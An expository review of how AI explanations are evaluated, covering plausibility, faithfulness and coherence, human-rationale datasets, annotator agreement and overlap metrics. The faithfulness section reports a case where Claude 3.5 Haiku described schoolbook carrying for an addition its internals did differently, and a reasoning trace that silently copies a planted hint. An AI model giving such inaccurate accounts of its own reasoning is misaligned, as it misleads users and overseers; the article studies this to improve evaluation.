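# Judging AI explanations by plausibility, coherence and user studies

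## What plausibility, coherence and faithfulness mean

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning systems understandable to people. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation as a presentation of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms a person can understand. A bank customer may want one to contest a loan decision, and a developer may want one to find a bug. An explanation can read well and still mislead them, so researchers evaluate explanations. Some compare an explanation with the reasons people give, or check whether its statements fit together. Others run studies to see what people can do with it. The terms for the properties they evaluate vary between papers, and the same term can refer to different properties.

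### Kinds of explanation

A model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative might output "positive" for the sentence "The plot drags but the lead actress is superb and funny".

A highlight explanation marks the parts of the input that supposedly drove this output, here perhaps "superb" and "funny". Many methods start by giving each word a score. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes these scores as a list (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ estimates how much word i mattered to the prediction. One way to get the scores is to delete each word in turn and record how much the output changes. Suppose the model's confidence in "positive" is 0.92, and falls to 0.60 without "superb" and to 0.85 without "funny". The two words then score 0.32 and 0.07. Single-word scores miss the relations between words, such as how "but" contrasts the praise with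 the complaint, so some methods score pairs of words or phrases instead.

*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets of human explanations, describes two further properties a highlight may have. A highlight is sufficient if the marked words alone support the prediction, and comprehensive if the remaining words do not support it. "Superb" may be sufficient for "positive", but it is not comprehensive, because the remaining word "funny" also supports "positive".

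A written explanation uses ordinary sentences, such as "The reviewer finds the plot slow, but the praise for the actress outweighs that." Unlike a highlight, it can include facts that are missing from the input. In one of Wiegreffe and Marasović's examples, a dog runs on a race track in one sentence and around its owner's yard in another, and the label is "contradiction". The explanation is that a race track is not usually in someone's yard.

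A written explanation may come from a person, a separate model, or the model that made the prediction. When a language model explains its own answer, the result is called a self-explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model generates this text by the same process as the answer, without access to any record of how it produced the answer.

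A reasoning trace, often called a chain of thought, is the text that a model produces before its final answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a trace for a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, which calculates a hypotenuse of 13 cm and then adds the three sides to get a perimeter of 30 cm. Herrewijnen and colleagues count such traces among self-explanations. There is good reason to distinguish traces from explanations written after the answer, because only a trace can have helped to cause the answer, though it need not have.

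### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the definitions that most later work cites. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that led to the model's output.

Plausibility and faithfulness can each occur without the other. Suppose the review model learned from data in which films with a much-discussed "lead actress" happened to get good reviews, and it now relies on that phrase and ignores the adjectives. Highlighting "superb" and "funny" would then be plausible but unfaithful, while highlighting "lead actress" would be faithful but implausible. Jacovi and Goldberg mention that developers commonly train a separate text generator on explanations people wrote and attach it to the classifier. This risks producing plausible but unfaithful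 explanations, because the generator learns what people tend to write about such reviews and nothing guarantees that its text matches what the classifier did.

Their example of the harm is recidivism prediction. A judge sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. That belief has legal consequences. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, because an odd-looking one would at least give the judge a reason to ask questions.

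The warning predates these definitions, and Jacovi and Goldberg credit Herman (2017) for it. *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* distinguished descriptive explanations, which match the underlying model as closely as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some of that match to suit the user's preferences and knowledge. Users tend to trust and understand models that fit their expectations. If a user understands the problem poorly, human evaluation will at some point start to reward explanations that fit that poor understanding, even as they match the model less closely. Herman expected publication to make this worse, since researchers imitate the methods with the best scores and may copy a bias that nobody has identified.

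One of Herman's remedies was to build the most accurate explanation possible, such as a decision tree 40 levels deep, and only then cut it to 10 levels for human readers. Comparing the two trees shows how much accuracy the simplification loses. Written explanations have no obvious equivalent of the 40-level tree, and *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (2024) notes that researchers often interpret free text as persuasive explanations.

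Reasoning traces need a more detailed account of faithfulness, because they contain several steps. Barez and colleagues ask four things of a trace:

- **Causal relevance.** Each step matters to the conclusion. If replacing a step with its negation leaves the answer unchanged, the step was idle.
- **Causal dependence.** The conclusion rests on the stated reasoning. If someone slips the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" into the triangle problem, and the model copies 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint, the trace hides the real reason for the answer.
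- **Completeness.** The trace discloses all the critical causes, though it need not list every internal computation.
- **Soundness.** The steps follow the proper standards of reasoning, such as logic or law.

Soundness is hard to reconcile with the other three conditions, because an accurate trace of bad reasoning would be unsound. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that a model can reason badly, yet they treat all four conditions as necessary. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition avoids this problem because it requires only an accurate account of the model's process, even if that process is poor.

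Barez and colleagues describe a case from earlier work on the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku in which a self-explanation fails on completeness. Researchers traced the model's internal activity as it added 36 and 59, and found that it combined addition features with something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying. Most readers would find that description convincing.

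Plausibility and faithfulness often go by other names. Jacovi and Goldberg list "persuasiveness" for plausibility, and "fidelity" and "descriptive accuracy" among the names for faithfulness. Nauta and colleagues call faithfulness "correctness" and instead use "fidelity" for how often a simple stand-in model gives the same outputs as the original. They stress that two models can agree on every output and still reason differently.

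### What people judge when they judge plausibility

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) distinguishes a broad and a narrow sense of plausibility. In the broad sense, people look at an explanation and say how reasonable it seems. In the narrow sense, a program computes how far the explanation overlaps with a human rationale, meaning the reasons that a person marked or wrote down earlier for the same item (the formulas come with the scoring of highlights).

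The narrow and broad senses can disagree on the film review. If an annotator marked "superb and funny" and the model highlighted "the lead actress is superb", only one word matches, so the overlap is low, but a reader might still find the highlight convincing. The narrow sense is much easier to measure, but it approximates the broad one, and how well it does so depends on whose reasons serve as the reference. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that people often explain the same decision differently, especially in subjective tasks such as spotting hate speech, so a single reference penalises other valid explanations. The broad sense also depends on the reader. A layperson may accept an explanation full of medical terms in which a doctor sees an error.

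People can also rate the answer instead of the explanation. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had people rate answers to commonsense questions from 1 ("impossible") to 5 ("very likely"). One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and one answer was "bedroom". Raters also saw arguments by the language model GPT-4o for the answer, against it, or both. The paper compares their ratings with those from an earlier study without arguments.

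Arguments against the correct answers lowered their mean rating by more than a point in both question sets. Arguments in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers by a little under half a point, but lowered those of correct answers by 0.26 and 0.44 points in the two sets. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for the "plausibility" of something obvious undersells it. Their raters did not score the arguments themselves, so the study infers how persuasive an argument was from the change in the answer's rating. Asking raters "how convincing is this explanation?" would measure something else, because a person can agree that the film review is positive and still find "because it contains the word *plot*" an unconvincing reason.

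### Three meanings of "coherence"

An explanation is coherent, in the most useful sense of the word, if its statements do not contradict one another and together support the conclusion. "The reviewer dislikes everything about the film. The reviewer praises the actress. So the review is positive" fails this test, and a reader can see that without knowing anything about films or the model. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) applies a version of the test to reasoning traces by automatically detecting contradictions between steps.

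"Coherent" can also mean that a text reads smoothly. "Actress superb. Funny too. Plot slow, outweighed" is consistent but choppy, and many fluent paragraphs contradict themselves. *Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025), a scoring guide for written explanations, calls smoothness "cohesion" and lists it under language, with grammar and word choice. It lists coherence and plausibility as separate items under content. Sun's definition of plausibility includes whether an explanation "appears coherent and understandable by humans", so tidier prose can raise a plausibility rating.

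In a third usage, coherence means fit with what the reader already believes. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues cite the computer scientist Tim Miller, who found in a survey of social-science research that "coherence with prior beliefs" is among the main criteria people use to evaluate explanations. Nauta and colleagues use the term the same way in their review, which sorts explanation quality into twelve properties. They define "Coherence" as agreement with background knowledge, beliefs and general consensus, and describe it as plausibility or reasonableness to users. They distinguish this external coherence from internal coherence, in which the parts of an explanation fit together. A "coherence" score in their scheme is therefore what Jacovi and Goldberg would call a plausibility score, and it doesn't show whether an explanation contradicts itself.

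Nauta and colleagues illustrate the limits of judging explanations by how well they match human expectations with a well-known classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. An explanation that highlights the snow scores badly against an outline of the animal, even though it correctly shows what this flawed classifier relies on.

The property was nonetheless popular. The review covers papers from twelve computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020, of which 312 introduced a new explanation method. According to *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, which calls the property by its more usual name, plausibility, 181 of those 312 papers contained at least one quantitative evaluation, and 68 of the 181 (37.6%) used plausibility. That made it the most frequently used of the twelve properties. The figure describes a period when most explanation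 methods dealt with classifiers and produced importance scores or heatmaps, before self-explanations from large language models became common.

*EXCODER* (2026), a paper on time series classification, still takes the term "coherence" from the twelve properties and measures it as agreement between different explanation methods. Nauta and colleagues had suggested this measure as a fallback for cases without a human reference. A high score means that the methods produce similar explanations, but not necessarily ones that people would find reasonable.

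### Three levels of evaluation

A researcher testing any of these properties has to decide how close the test should come to real use. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sets out three levels, each used to answer a different question.

Application-grounded evaluation tests whether an explanation helps its intended users do their real task, or part of it. For example, doctors make diagnoses with the help of explanations, or students use homework hints and then sit a test. Doshi-Velez and Kim want such studies to include explanations by human experts as a baseline, because doing better than no explanation at all is easy. These studies provide direct evidence, but it is expensive to collect.

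Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part. It tests whether people can understand and use this kind of explanation in general. Participants may choose the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. For example, given the explanation of the film review, they might predict the output for "The actress drags but the plot is superb". In counterfactual simulation, they say what would have to change in the input for the model to output "negative". Galvan-Sosa and colleagues place their scoring guide at this level because it rates general quality without a particular end use in mind.

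Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no human participants. It judges an explanation by a formal property that stands in for quality, such as the number of words in a highlight or the depth of a decision tree. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once studies with people have validated the kind of model or measure being used, though they also allow it when the method is immature or experiments on people would be unethical. They say this kind of evaluation uses "proxy tasks", but in work on user studies that phrase usually means simplified tasks for human participants, such as guessing the AI's output.

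Computed overlap with human rationales is hard to classify in this scheme. Nauta and colleagues treat it as evaluation without users because a program does all the scoring, while *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* treats it as human-grounded evaluation because the reference rationales encode human knowledge. Readers who see the label "human-grounded" should therefore check whether any person saw the explanations.

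Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that the levels should inform one another. Simplified tasks should be based on real ones, and a formula should be used only if its scores track performance in real use. They imagined a large table of real tasks against explanation methods, with a measured result in every cell, which researchers could use to learn which simpler tests predict the results of tests on real tasks. Filling even part of the table would take many studies with working professionals, and such studies were rare. In Nauta and colleagues' sample, 22% of the papers that introduced a method tested it on people, and 23% of those studies used domain experts, so about one in twenty of these papers tested its method on domain experts.

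## Collecting human reasons to compare against

To compute how far an explanation matches the reasons people give, a researcher needs a record of those reasons. Many studies use *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark that combines seven English datasets in which people marked the text that supports an answer. In four of the datasets, annotators judged whether film reviews were positive, whether Wikipedia text supported a claim (FEVER), whether the answer to a question about a Wikipedia passage was yes or no (BoolQ), and whether clinical trial reports found that a treatment had an effect (Evidence Inference). The others include MultiRC, which contains reading-comprehension questions, and CoS-E, which contains multiple-choice questions that need common sense.

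The remaining dataset, e-SNLI, is for natural language inference (NLI). Given a sentence called the premise, a reader decides whether another sentence, the hypothesis, is true (entailment), false (contradiction) or possibly either (neutral). Much of the research on how people's reasons differ uses this task.

### The question and the label

For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) showed crowd workers pairs of sentences with their labels and asked why the sentences in each pair were related in that way. Workers had to justify the given label even if they would have chosen a different one. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) calls an explanation "ecologically valid" if the same annotator provides both the label and the explanation, and notes that many datasets don't meet this condition.

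For *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) had 48 native English speakers choose one or more labels for each premise and hypothesis pair they saw and explain their own choice. The resulting dataset, LiveNLI, has at least ten responses for each of 122 pairs.

Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, also let annotators choose the answer themselves, partly because people are bad at explaining other people's decisions. But two people who choose different answers will naturally mark different words, so a fair comparison of their reasons has to leave out the items they disagreed on. Each item had six annotators, and all six chose the same label for 209 of 480 items in one sentiment dataset and the same answer for only 161 of 500 questions from CoS-E.

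Showing people the label therefore takes less work, and it is defensible if the aim is to collect support for a settled answer. But it reveals little about how people would have reached an answer themselves.

### How much text to mark

Annotators may mark words, longer spans or whole sentences. In ERASER's training data, the average marked passage is 1.8 tokens long in e-SNLI (a token is roughly a word or punctuation mark), 7.7 in the film reviews, 31 in FEVER and 110 in BoolQ. A method that highlights single words will match a BoolQ reference badly even if every word it picks is from the right passage.

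Annotators also need to know whether to mark all the evidence for an answer or only enough to support it. In three of ERASER's datasets (the film reviews, BoolQ and Evidence Inference), the original annotators had not necessarily marked all of it. DeYoung and colleagues had new annotators mark some of these documents exhaustively. The ordinary marks cover 7.45% of the text in the validation set of film reviews, while the exhaustive marks cover 19.10% of the text in 50 reviews. In Evidence Inference, the share rose from 1.38% to 4.47%.

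If annotators mark only enough evidence to justify their answer, a method can be penalised for highlighting good evidence they had no reason to mark. Asking them to mark all the relevant evidence avoids this, and also lets researchers test whether a method found all of it.

### Who annotates, and how many

Exhaustive marking by experts is expensive. For the trial reports, DeYoung and colleagues hired four medical professionals, who took 31 minutes per document at an average cost of $13. Each document was marked by only one professional, which DeYoung and colleagues considered appropriate given the professionals' expertise. They expected high agreement, but it can't be measured without a second set of marks on the same documents.

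Crowd workers are cheaper and need more checking. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk according to their approval rate, the share of their past work that clients had accepted. The workers had to mark the important words in CoS-E questions, and the instructions warned that blank responses, with no words marked, would be rejected. Among workers with approval rates above 80%, about 17% of responses were still blank. Among those above 95%, about 1.7% were blank, but some workers marked only the first word, or random function words such as "the". Even the platform's "master" qualification did not keep out careless workers, so Chiang and Lee selected their annotators by hand for the rest of the study.

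*A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) reports that several attempts to use crowd workers failed because they struggled to open the study and follow all its parts. Two students and one of the researchers annotated the texts instead, after in-person instruction. In the last batch, weeks later, they marked three of the items again. Three items are too few for a reliable estimate, but repeating items is a sound way to check whether some of the disagreement between people comes from individuals marking different words each time.

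The number of annotators per example limits what researchers can learn from a dataset. In e-SNLI, the validation and test sets have three explanations per sentence pair, but the training set has only one, so it contains no information about disagreement between annotators.

The same method can also get a different plausibility score depending on the backgrounds of the annotators who supplied the reference. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues recruited people from three ethnic groups, each split into younger and older annotators, and analysed responses from 744 of them. Even where all six groups chose the same label, they marked somewhat different words. White annotators' marks were on average the most similar to other people's, and in the sentiment tasks young Black annotators' marks were the least similar. The researchers then extracted highlights from 16 language models. On the sentiment datasets,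 these generally matched older annotators' marks better than younger ones', except among white annotators on one dataset.

### How instructions shape the marks

The rules for e-SNLI differed by label. For entailment, workers had to highlight at least one word in the premise and justify every part of the hypothesis that did not appear there. For contradiction, they had to highlight at least one word in each sentence but needed to state only one conflict. For neutral pairs, they could highlight words only in the hypothesis.

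In one neutral pair, the premise describes a woman standing behind a laughing child in a swing, and the hypothesis is that a young mother is playing with her daughter. The worker wrote that "child" does not imply "daughter" and "woman" does not imply "mother". All four words matter to this reasoning, but the rules allowed the worker to highlight only "daughter" and "mother". A method that also highlighted "child" and "woman" would lose points for it.

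The annotation rules also affect how much text people mark. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) calculated in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* that the marks cover close to 40% of the text in entailment pairs and 16% in neutral ones. The written explanations differ by label too. Camburu and colleagues trained a network to predict the label from the explanation alone, and it was right 96.83% of the time.

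Chiang and Lee tested the effect of instructions. Three hand-selected workers marked each of 100 items from CoS-E and 100 from SST-2, a dataset of short film-review excerpts, under each of seven instructions. Four were vague requests for the "words" or "parts" that "support" the answer or are "critical for predicting" it. Two added example annotations of either single words or longer phrases. Under the last, which was precise, workers were to mark a word if removing it would make them less confident in the answer.

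In SST-2, workers marked 21% of the words when given the precise instruction and 45% after seeing examples with long phrases. They agreed with each other most under the precise instruction, and seeing examples did not make them agree more.

The choice of instruction even changed which explanation method looked best. Chiang and Lee compared five methods of scoring words, measuring plausibility by agreement with the human marks. Integrated Gradients, which scores a word by how sensitive the model's output is to it, came first with 0.47 when workers had followed the precise instruction. It came third with 0.34 when compared with marks from workers who had seen long examples. Both comparisons used the same model and highlights, except for a cutoff that matched the number of highlighted words to the human marks.

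Results can differ even when the instruction is precise. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues used nearly the same wording for CoS-E as Chiang and Lee, but their annotators marked 33% of the words, compared with 20% in Chiang and Lee's study. The two studies used different items and workers, and Thorn Jakobsen's annotators were justifying their own answers.

Existing datasets may not fully document how they were annotated. According to Chiang and Lee's review of ERASER, the three datasets with newly collected marks come with information about the annotators but no detailed instructions, while the other four come with instructions but little information about the annotators.

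### Measuring agreement

Two people who each mark only a few words will agree on most of a text simply because both left most of it unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed share of words on which two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share expected if each had marked the same number of words at random, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Suppose two annotators each mark 10 words of a 100-word review, and 6 of these are the same. They agree on those 6 words and on the 86 that neither marked, so pₒ is 0.92. By chance they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 of the words. Kappa is therefore 0.10 / 0.18, or about 0.56, much lower than the raw agreement of 0.92. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

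Krippendorff's alpha has the same endpoints but is calculated from disagreement, as 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of annotators, allows for missing responses, and can count some disagreements as worse than others.

DeYoung and colleagues report these kappas for ERASER:

| Dataset | Mean kappa | Documents | Comparison |
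|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 0.85 | 24 | Research team against existing marks |
| e-SNLI | 0.74 | 9,807 | Each of three workers against their majority vote |
| MultiRC | 0.73 | 99 | Research team against existing marks |
| Film reviews | 0.71 | 96 | Each of two annotators against their majority vote |
| BoolQ | 0.62 | 199 | Each of three workers against their majority vote |
| CoS-E | 0.62 | 100 | Research team against existing marks |
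| Evidence Inference | none | none | One professional per document |

They describe all of these values as substantial agreement or better, but the highest kappa, for FEVER, is based on by far the fewest documents. The values are also averages, and agreement varies widely between items, with a standard deviation of 0.31 for CoS-E.

In the three datasets that compare individuals with a majority vote, each annotator's own marks count towards that majority, which raises the agreement. With only two annotators, a majority presumably means that both marked the word, so each person's marks will contain nearly everything in the majority version. The film reviews fit this pattern, since on average an annotator marked 99% of the words in the majority version, but only 69% of the words an annotator marked were in it. Comparing the two people directly would probably have given a lower kappa.

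Agreement can be lower still when the task is subjective. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports alphas for two collections of social media posts. HateXplain contains 20,000 posts in English. Three annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and alpha was 0.42 for the labels and 0.49 for the marked words. HateBRXplain contains 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians. Two experts labelled each comment as offensive or not offensive, and alpha was 0.75 for the labels and 0.62 for the marked words.

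The higher agreement in HateBRXplain, the Portuguese dataset, could be due to its expert annotators, its use of two classes instead of three, or its much narrower range of subjects. Separating these effects would require experts and laypeople to mark the same posts under the same instructions.

### Errors and legitimate differences

Low agreement may mean that annotators were careless, or that they had different good reasons. Some errors are obvious. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) found the sentence "Rivers flow trough valleys" as the explanation for 119 of the 1,221 development questions in CoS-E, though it seemed valid for only one.

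Other errors depend on the standard applied. Camburu and colleagues graded 1,000 of their explanations by hand and put the error rate at 9.62% overall but 19.55% for entailment. The entailment rate was higher partly because workers often gave only one element of the hypothesis, which was enough for the other two labels, when an entailment explanation had to cover every new element.

An explanation can show that someone misread the text, which helps to distinguish mistakes from real differences of interpretation. Jiang and colleagues found six responses based on a misreading, on three of their 122 pairs. Most of the remaining variation in labels came with legitimate explanations. They also could not use the standard check for careless workers, which is to include questions with known answers, because people had good reasons for answering these differently too. For VariErr, another NLI dataset,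 people also judged whether each explanation was valid.

People can agree on a label for different reasons. In one LiveNLI pair, the speaker is sick of winter because everything looks dead, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." Two annotators chose contradiction. One pointed out that the speaker was talking about winter, not summer, and the other inferred that someone who hates dead foliage probably loves summer. Jiang and colleagues found clear differences of this kind in 16 of the 122 pairs, or about 13%.

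*LiTEx* (2025) gives a much higher figure. It sorts explanations into eight types of reasoning, such as pointing out that something is not mentioned or drawing on knowledge of social norms. Of 1,002 pairs from e-SNLI, 613 (61.2%) had explanations of more than one type, even though all the workers explaining a pair had been given the same label. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because Jiang and colleagues counted only very different explanations, while *LiTEx* counted any difference in type and split some long explanations into parts first. Both studies show that one person's reasons are often not the only good ones.

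Annotators can also give the same reason for different labels. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) discusses a pair in which an author starts a study with some hunches and the hypothesis is that these hunches weren't realistic. Two annotators gave the reason that the text does not say whether the hunches were realistic, but one labelled the hypothesis neutral and the other labelled it contradicted.

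In LiveNLI and VariErr, Hong and colleagues found that annotators who used the same type of reasoning usually chose the same label, but those who chose the same label often reasoned differently. This partly follows from how the categories are defined, since "not mentioned" naturally goes with "neutral". The study also found consistent differences between annotators. One LiveNLI annotator relied on inferences from world knowledge in 54% of explanations, and two others did so in 20% or less. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) also concludes from VariErr that annotators are not interchangeable.

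Even one person's reason for a label can change with the evidence. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, had the same five people judge each hypothesis twice, first against a written caption and later against the photograph the caption described. The researchers examined 850 pairs of explanations, all from items where the pattern of disagreement had changed. In 234 pairs the annotator kept the label and gave a similar reason, while in 157 the annotator kept the label but gave a different reason. Researchers who change the input, for example by replacing text with an image, should therefore collect human reasons again even if the labels stay the same.

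Highlights conceal many of these differences. In an example from *LiTEx*, two annotators both highlighted "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One meant that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. A model's highlights could match theirs without showing which reason, if either, the model used. It is worth collecting a short written explanation along with the highlights, and keeping each person's response separate even if the scoring later merges them into one reference.

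### Why a model has no gold rationale

Annotators explain why a label is right for a given text. They haven't seen the model, which may have reached the same label in another way, so even better annotation would not make their reasons a correct account of how the model chose the label.

Camburu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a model can predict 67% of the labels in SNLI, the natural language inference dataset that e-SNLI builds on, from the hypothesis alone, because words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" are common in contradictions. A faithful explanation of this model could not mention the premise, because the model does not receive it. But e-SNLI's rules require every reference explanation for a contradiction to include a word from the premise, so the faithful explanation would be marked down for leaving the premise out.

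Carton and colleagues measured how well human rationales fit what models actually respond to. They used six datasets, four of them from ERASER, and trained several kinds of model on each. To turn sufficiency and comprehensiveness into scores, they compared the model's confidence in its prediction on the full text (p_full) with its confidence when it saw only the marked words (p_marked) or only the rest (p_rest):

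sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p_full − p_marked)

comprehensiveness = max(0, p_full − p_rest)

If a model is 0.92 confident that a review is positive, 0.80 confident given only the marked words and 0.30 confident without them, sufficiency is 0.88 and comprehensiveness is 0.62.

Human rationales often scored poorly. RoBERTa, a neural language model, was the most accurate model tested, but in five of the six datasets human rationales were less sufficient for it than for simpler models such as logistic regression. Their comprehensiveness for RoBERTa ranged from about 0.3 to 0.5.

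Carton and colleagues traced some of the failures to the annotators. In a FEVER example about an album's release date, the human marks left out the album's title, and sufficiency was 0.005. In a dataset of personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, an annotator marked one insult and missed another. The model could still detect the attack from the unmarked insult, so comprehensiveness was 0.001.

In other cases the annotators had marked the text correctly. In one e-SNLI pair, a man sits on a couch in the premise and lies down on it in the hypothesis. They marked that conflict, but sufficiency was 0.002, apparently because the model had not learned that sitting and lying down exclude each other.

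The test can also give misleading scores. Annotators had nothing to mark in a harmless comment, but this empty rationale scored 0.971 for sufficiency because the model for personal attacks predicted "no attack" even when given an empty text. Carton and colleagues therefore rescaled the scores against the model's output on an empty input. After this, the rationales for harmless comments were barely more informative than no text.

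A low score on these tests can therefore come from an incomplete rationale, a model that reasons differently from people, or a quirk of the test. None of these makes the human marks a correct description of the model's process. A high score shows that the marked words are enough for the model's prediction, but not that the model connects them as a person would.

### What a human reference is good for

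Human reasons are an appropriate standard when the user wants evidence for an answer and does not need to know how the system found it. A fact-checker may want the sentence that refutes a claim, and a doctor may want the passage in a trial report that gives the result. Comparing the system's choice with passages marked by experts can show whether it found the right one, especially if the experts marked all the evidence.

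Human reasons can also help to find shortcuts that a model has learned. Camburu and colleagues mention a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy by relying on header words such as "Posting" and "Host". A sensible annotator would not mark these words as evidence of religious belief. A poor match between a highlight and human marks is a reason to inspect the model if the highlight is known to be faithful. Otherwise, the fault may lie in the highlight.

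Written reasons are harder to use as a reference, because people can express the same reason in many ways. Camburu and colleagues tried BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences that was developed for machine translation. Their model's explanations scored 22.40 against two human explanations, almost the same as a third human explanation, which scored 22.51. But when they read the model's explanations for 80 test pairs that it had labelled correctly, they judged only 34.68% correct, and they relied on human evaluation from then on.

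## Scoring highlights against human highlights

A model's highlight and a person's highlight are both selections from the same text, so a program can compare them word by word. DeYoung and colleagues proposed three measures for this in ERASER: token F1, intersection-over-union F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve. Toolkits such as *EvalxNLP* (2025), which compares explanation methods for text classifiers, still use all three.

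The film review from earlier, "The plot drags but the lead actress is superb and funny", has 11 words. Suppose three annotators agree that it is positive. Annotator A marks "superb" and "funny", B marks "actress is superb and funny", and C marks only "superb". Two models also predict "positive". Model X highlights the same two words as A, and Model Y highlights the same five words as B.

### Counting shared words

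Let M be the set of words the model highlights and H the set of words in the human reference. Precision is the share of the model's words that are in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference's words that the model highlighted. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high:

precision = |M ∩ H| / |M|

recall = |M ∩ H| / |H|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Scored against annotator A's highlights, Model Y has a precision of 2/5, because A marked only two of the five words Model Y highlighted. Its recall is 1, and its F1 is 0.57.

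Raw agreement is as misleading here as it is between annotators. A model that highlighted nothing would agree with A on nine of the 11 words, but its F1 would be 0. Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022) mention in *BAGEL*, a benchmark for models that process graphs, that earlier researchers switched from accuracy to precision because accuracy was too optimistic for small explanations. Rathee and colleagues also object to calling overlap with human marks "accuracy", since the model's reasons may differ from people's.

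Two practical details can change the score. Many models split words into pieces, so researchers must convert piece scores into word scores. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (2023) gives each word the highest score among its pieces. F1 is undefined when neither the model nor the annotator marks anything, as can happen with a harmless comment in a dataset of abusive ones. A paper should state how it treats such items.

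### Matching whole spans

Requiring a model to match a marked passage exactly would be too harsh, because one extra word rarely changes the meaning. DeYoung and colleagues therefore borrowed intersection-over-union (IOU) from computer vision. For two spans of text, IOU is the number of words in both divided by the number of words in either. They count a predicted span as a match if its IOU with any reference span is above 0.5, then compute precision, recall and F1 from matched spans instead of shared words.

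If B's five-word span is the reference, a model that highlights "superb and funny" has an IOU of 3/5. That is above the threshold, so it gets full credit. Model X highlights "superb" and "funny" as two separate one-word spans, each with an IOU of 1/5. Neither reaches the threshold, so Model X has an IOU F1 of 0, although its token F1 is 0.57.

The choice between IOU F1 and token F1 can change which method looks better. On ERASER's film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues tested a model that first selects words and then predicts from those words alone. When they trained its selection step on human marks, it had an IOU F1 of 0.124 and a token F1 of 0.285. When they trained the model on the labels only, its IOU F1 fell to 0.012, but its token F1 rose to 0.322. The second version probably selected more scattered words, which can count towards token F1 without forming a matching span.

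Researchers also use the name "IOU F1" for different calculations. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) uses no threshold and instead averages each span's best IOU with any span in the other set of highlights, which would give Model X 0.20 instead of 0. The formula in Muscato and colleagues' appendix computes a single IOU for all the highlighted words together and converts it to 2 × IOU / (1 + IOU), which equals token F1. Yet their results for the two measures differ widely, so they presumably used the 50% threshold mentioned in their main text. IOU F1 scores from two papers are comparable only if both used the same calculation.

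### Scoring a ranking of words

Computing F1 for a method that scores every word requires a cutoff. Models X and Y could be the same model with cutoffs at two and five words. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* takes the model's top k words, where k is the number of words in the human reference. The two sets are then the same size, so precision, recall and F1 are equal. This is a fair way to compare methods, but it supplies the right length, which would not be available in real use.

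The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) avoids choosing a cutoff. It starts with the highest-scoring word and adds the others in order, computing precision and recall each time. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, gives the formula as

AUPRC = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ

where Pₙ and Rₙ are the precision and recall after n steps. Suppose a model gives "superb" 0.32, "lead" 0.10, "funny" 0.07 and every other word less, and the reference is "superb" and "funny". After the first word, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5. The second word is wrong and adds nothing. The third raises recall to 1 at a precision of 2/3. AUPRC is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3, or 0.83.

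AUPRC depends only on the order of the words. It doesn't show whether the method would highlight a sensible number of them.

### Pointing at objects in images

Researchers often have no human highlights that explain an image's label, so they use outlines or boxes that annotators drew around objects. These only approximate human reasons, as a catalogue of evaluation methods from the German research centre DFKI points out.

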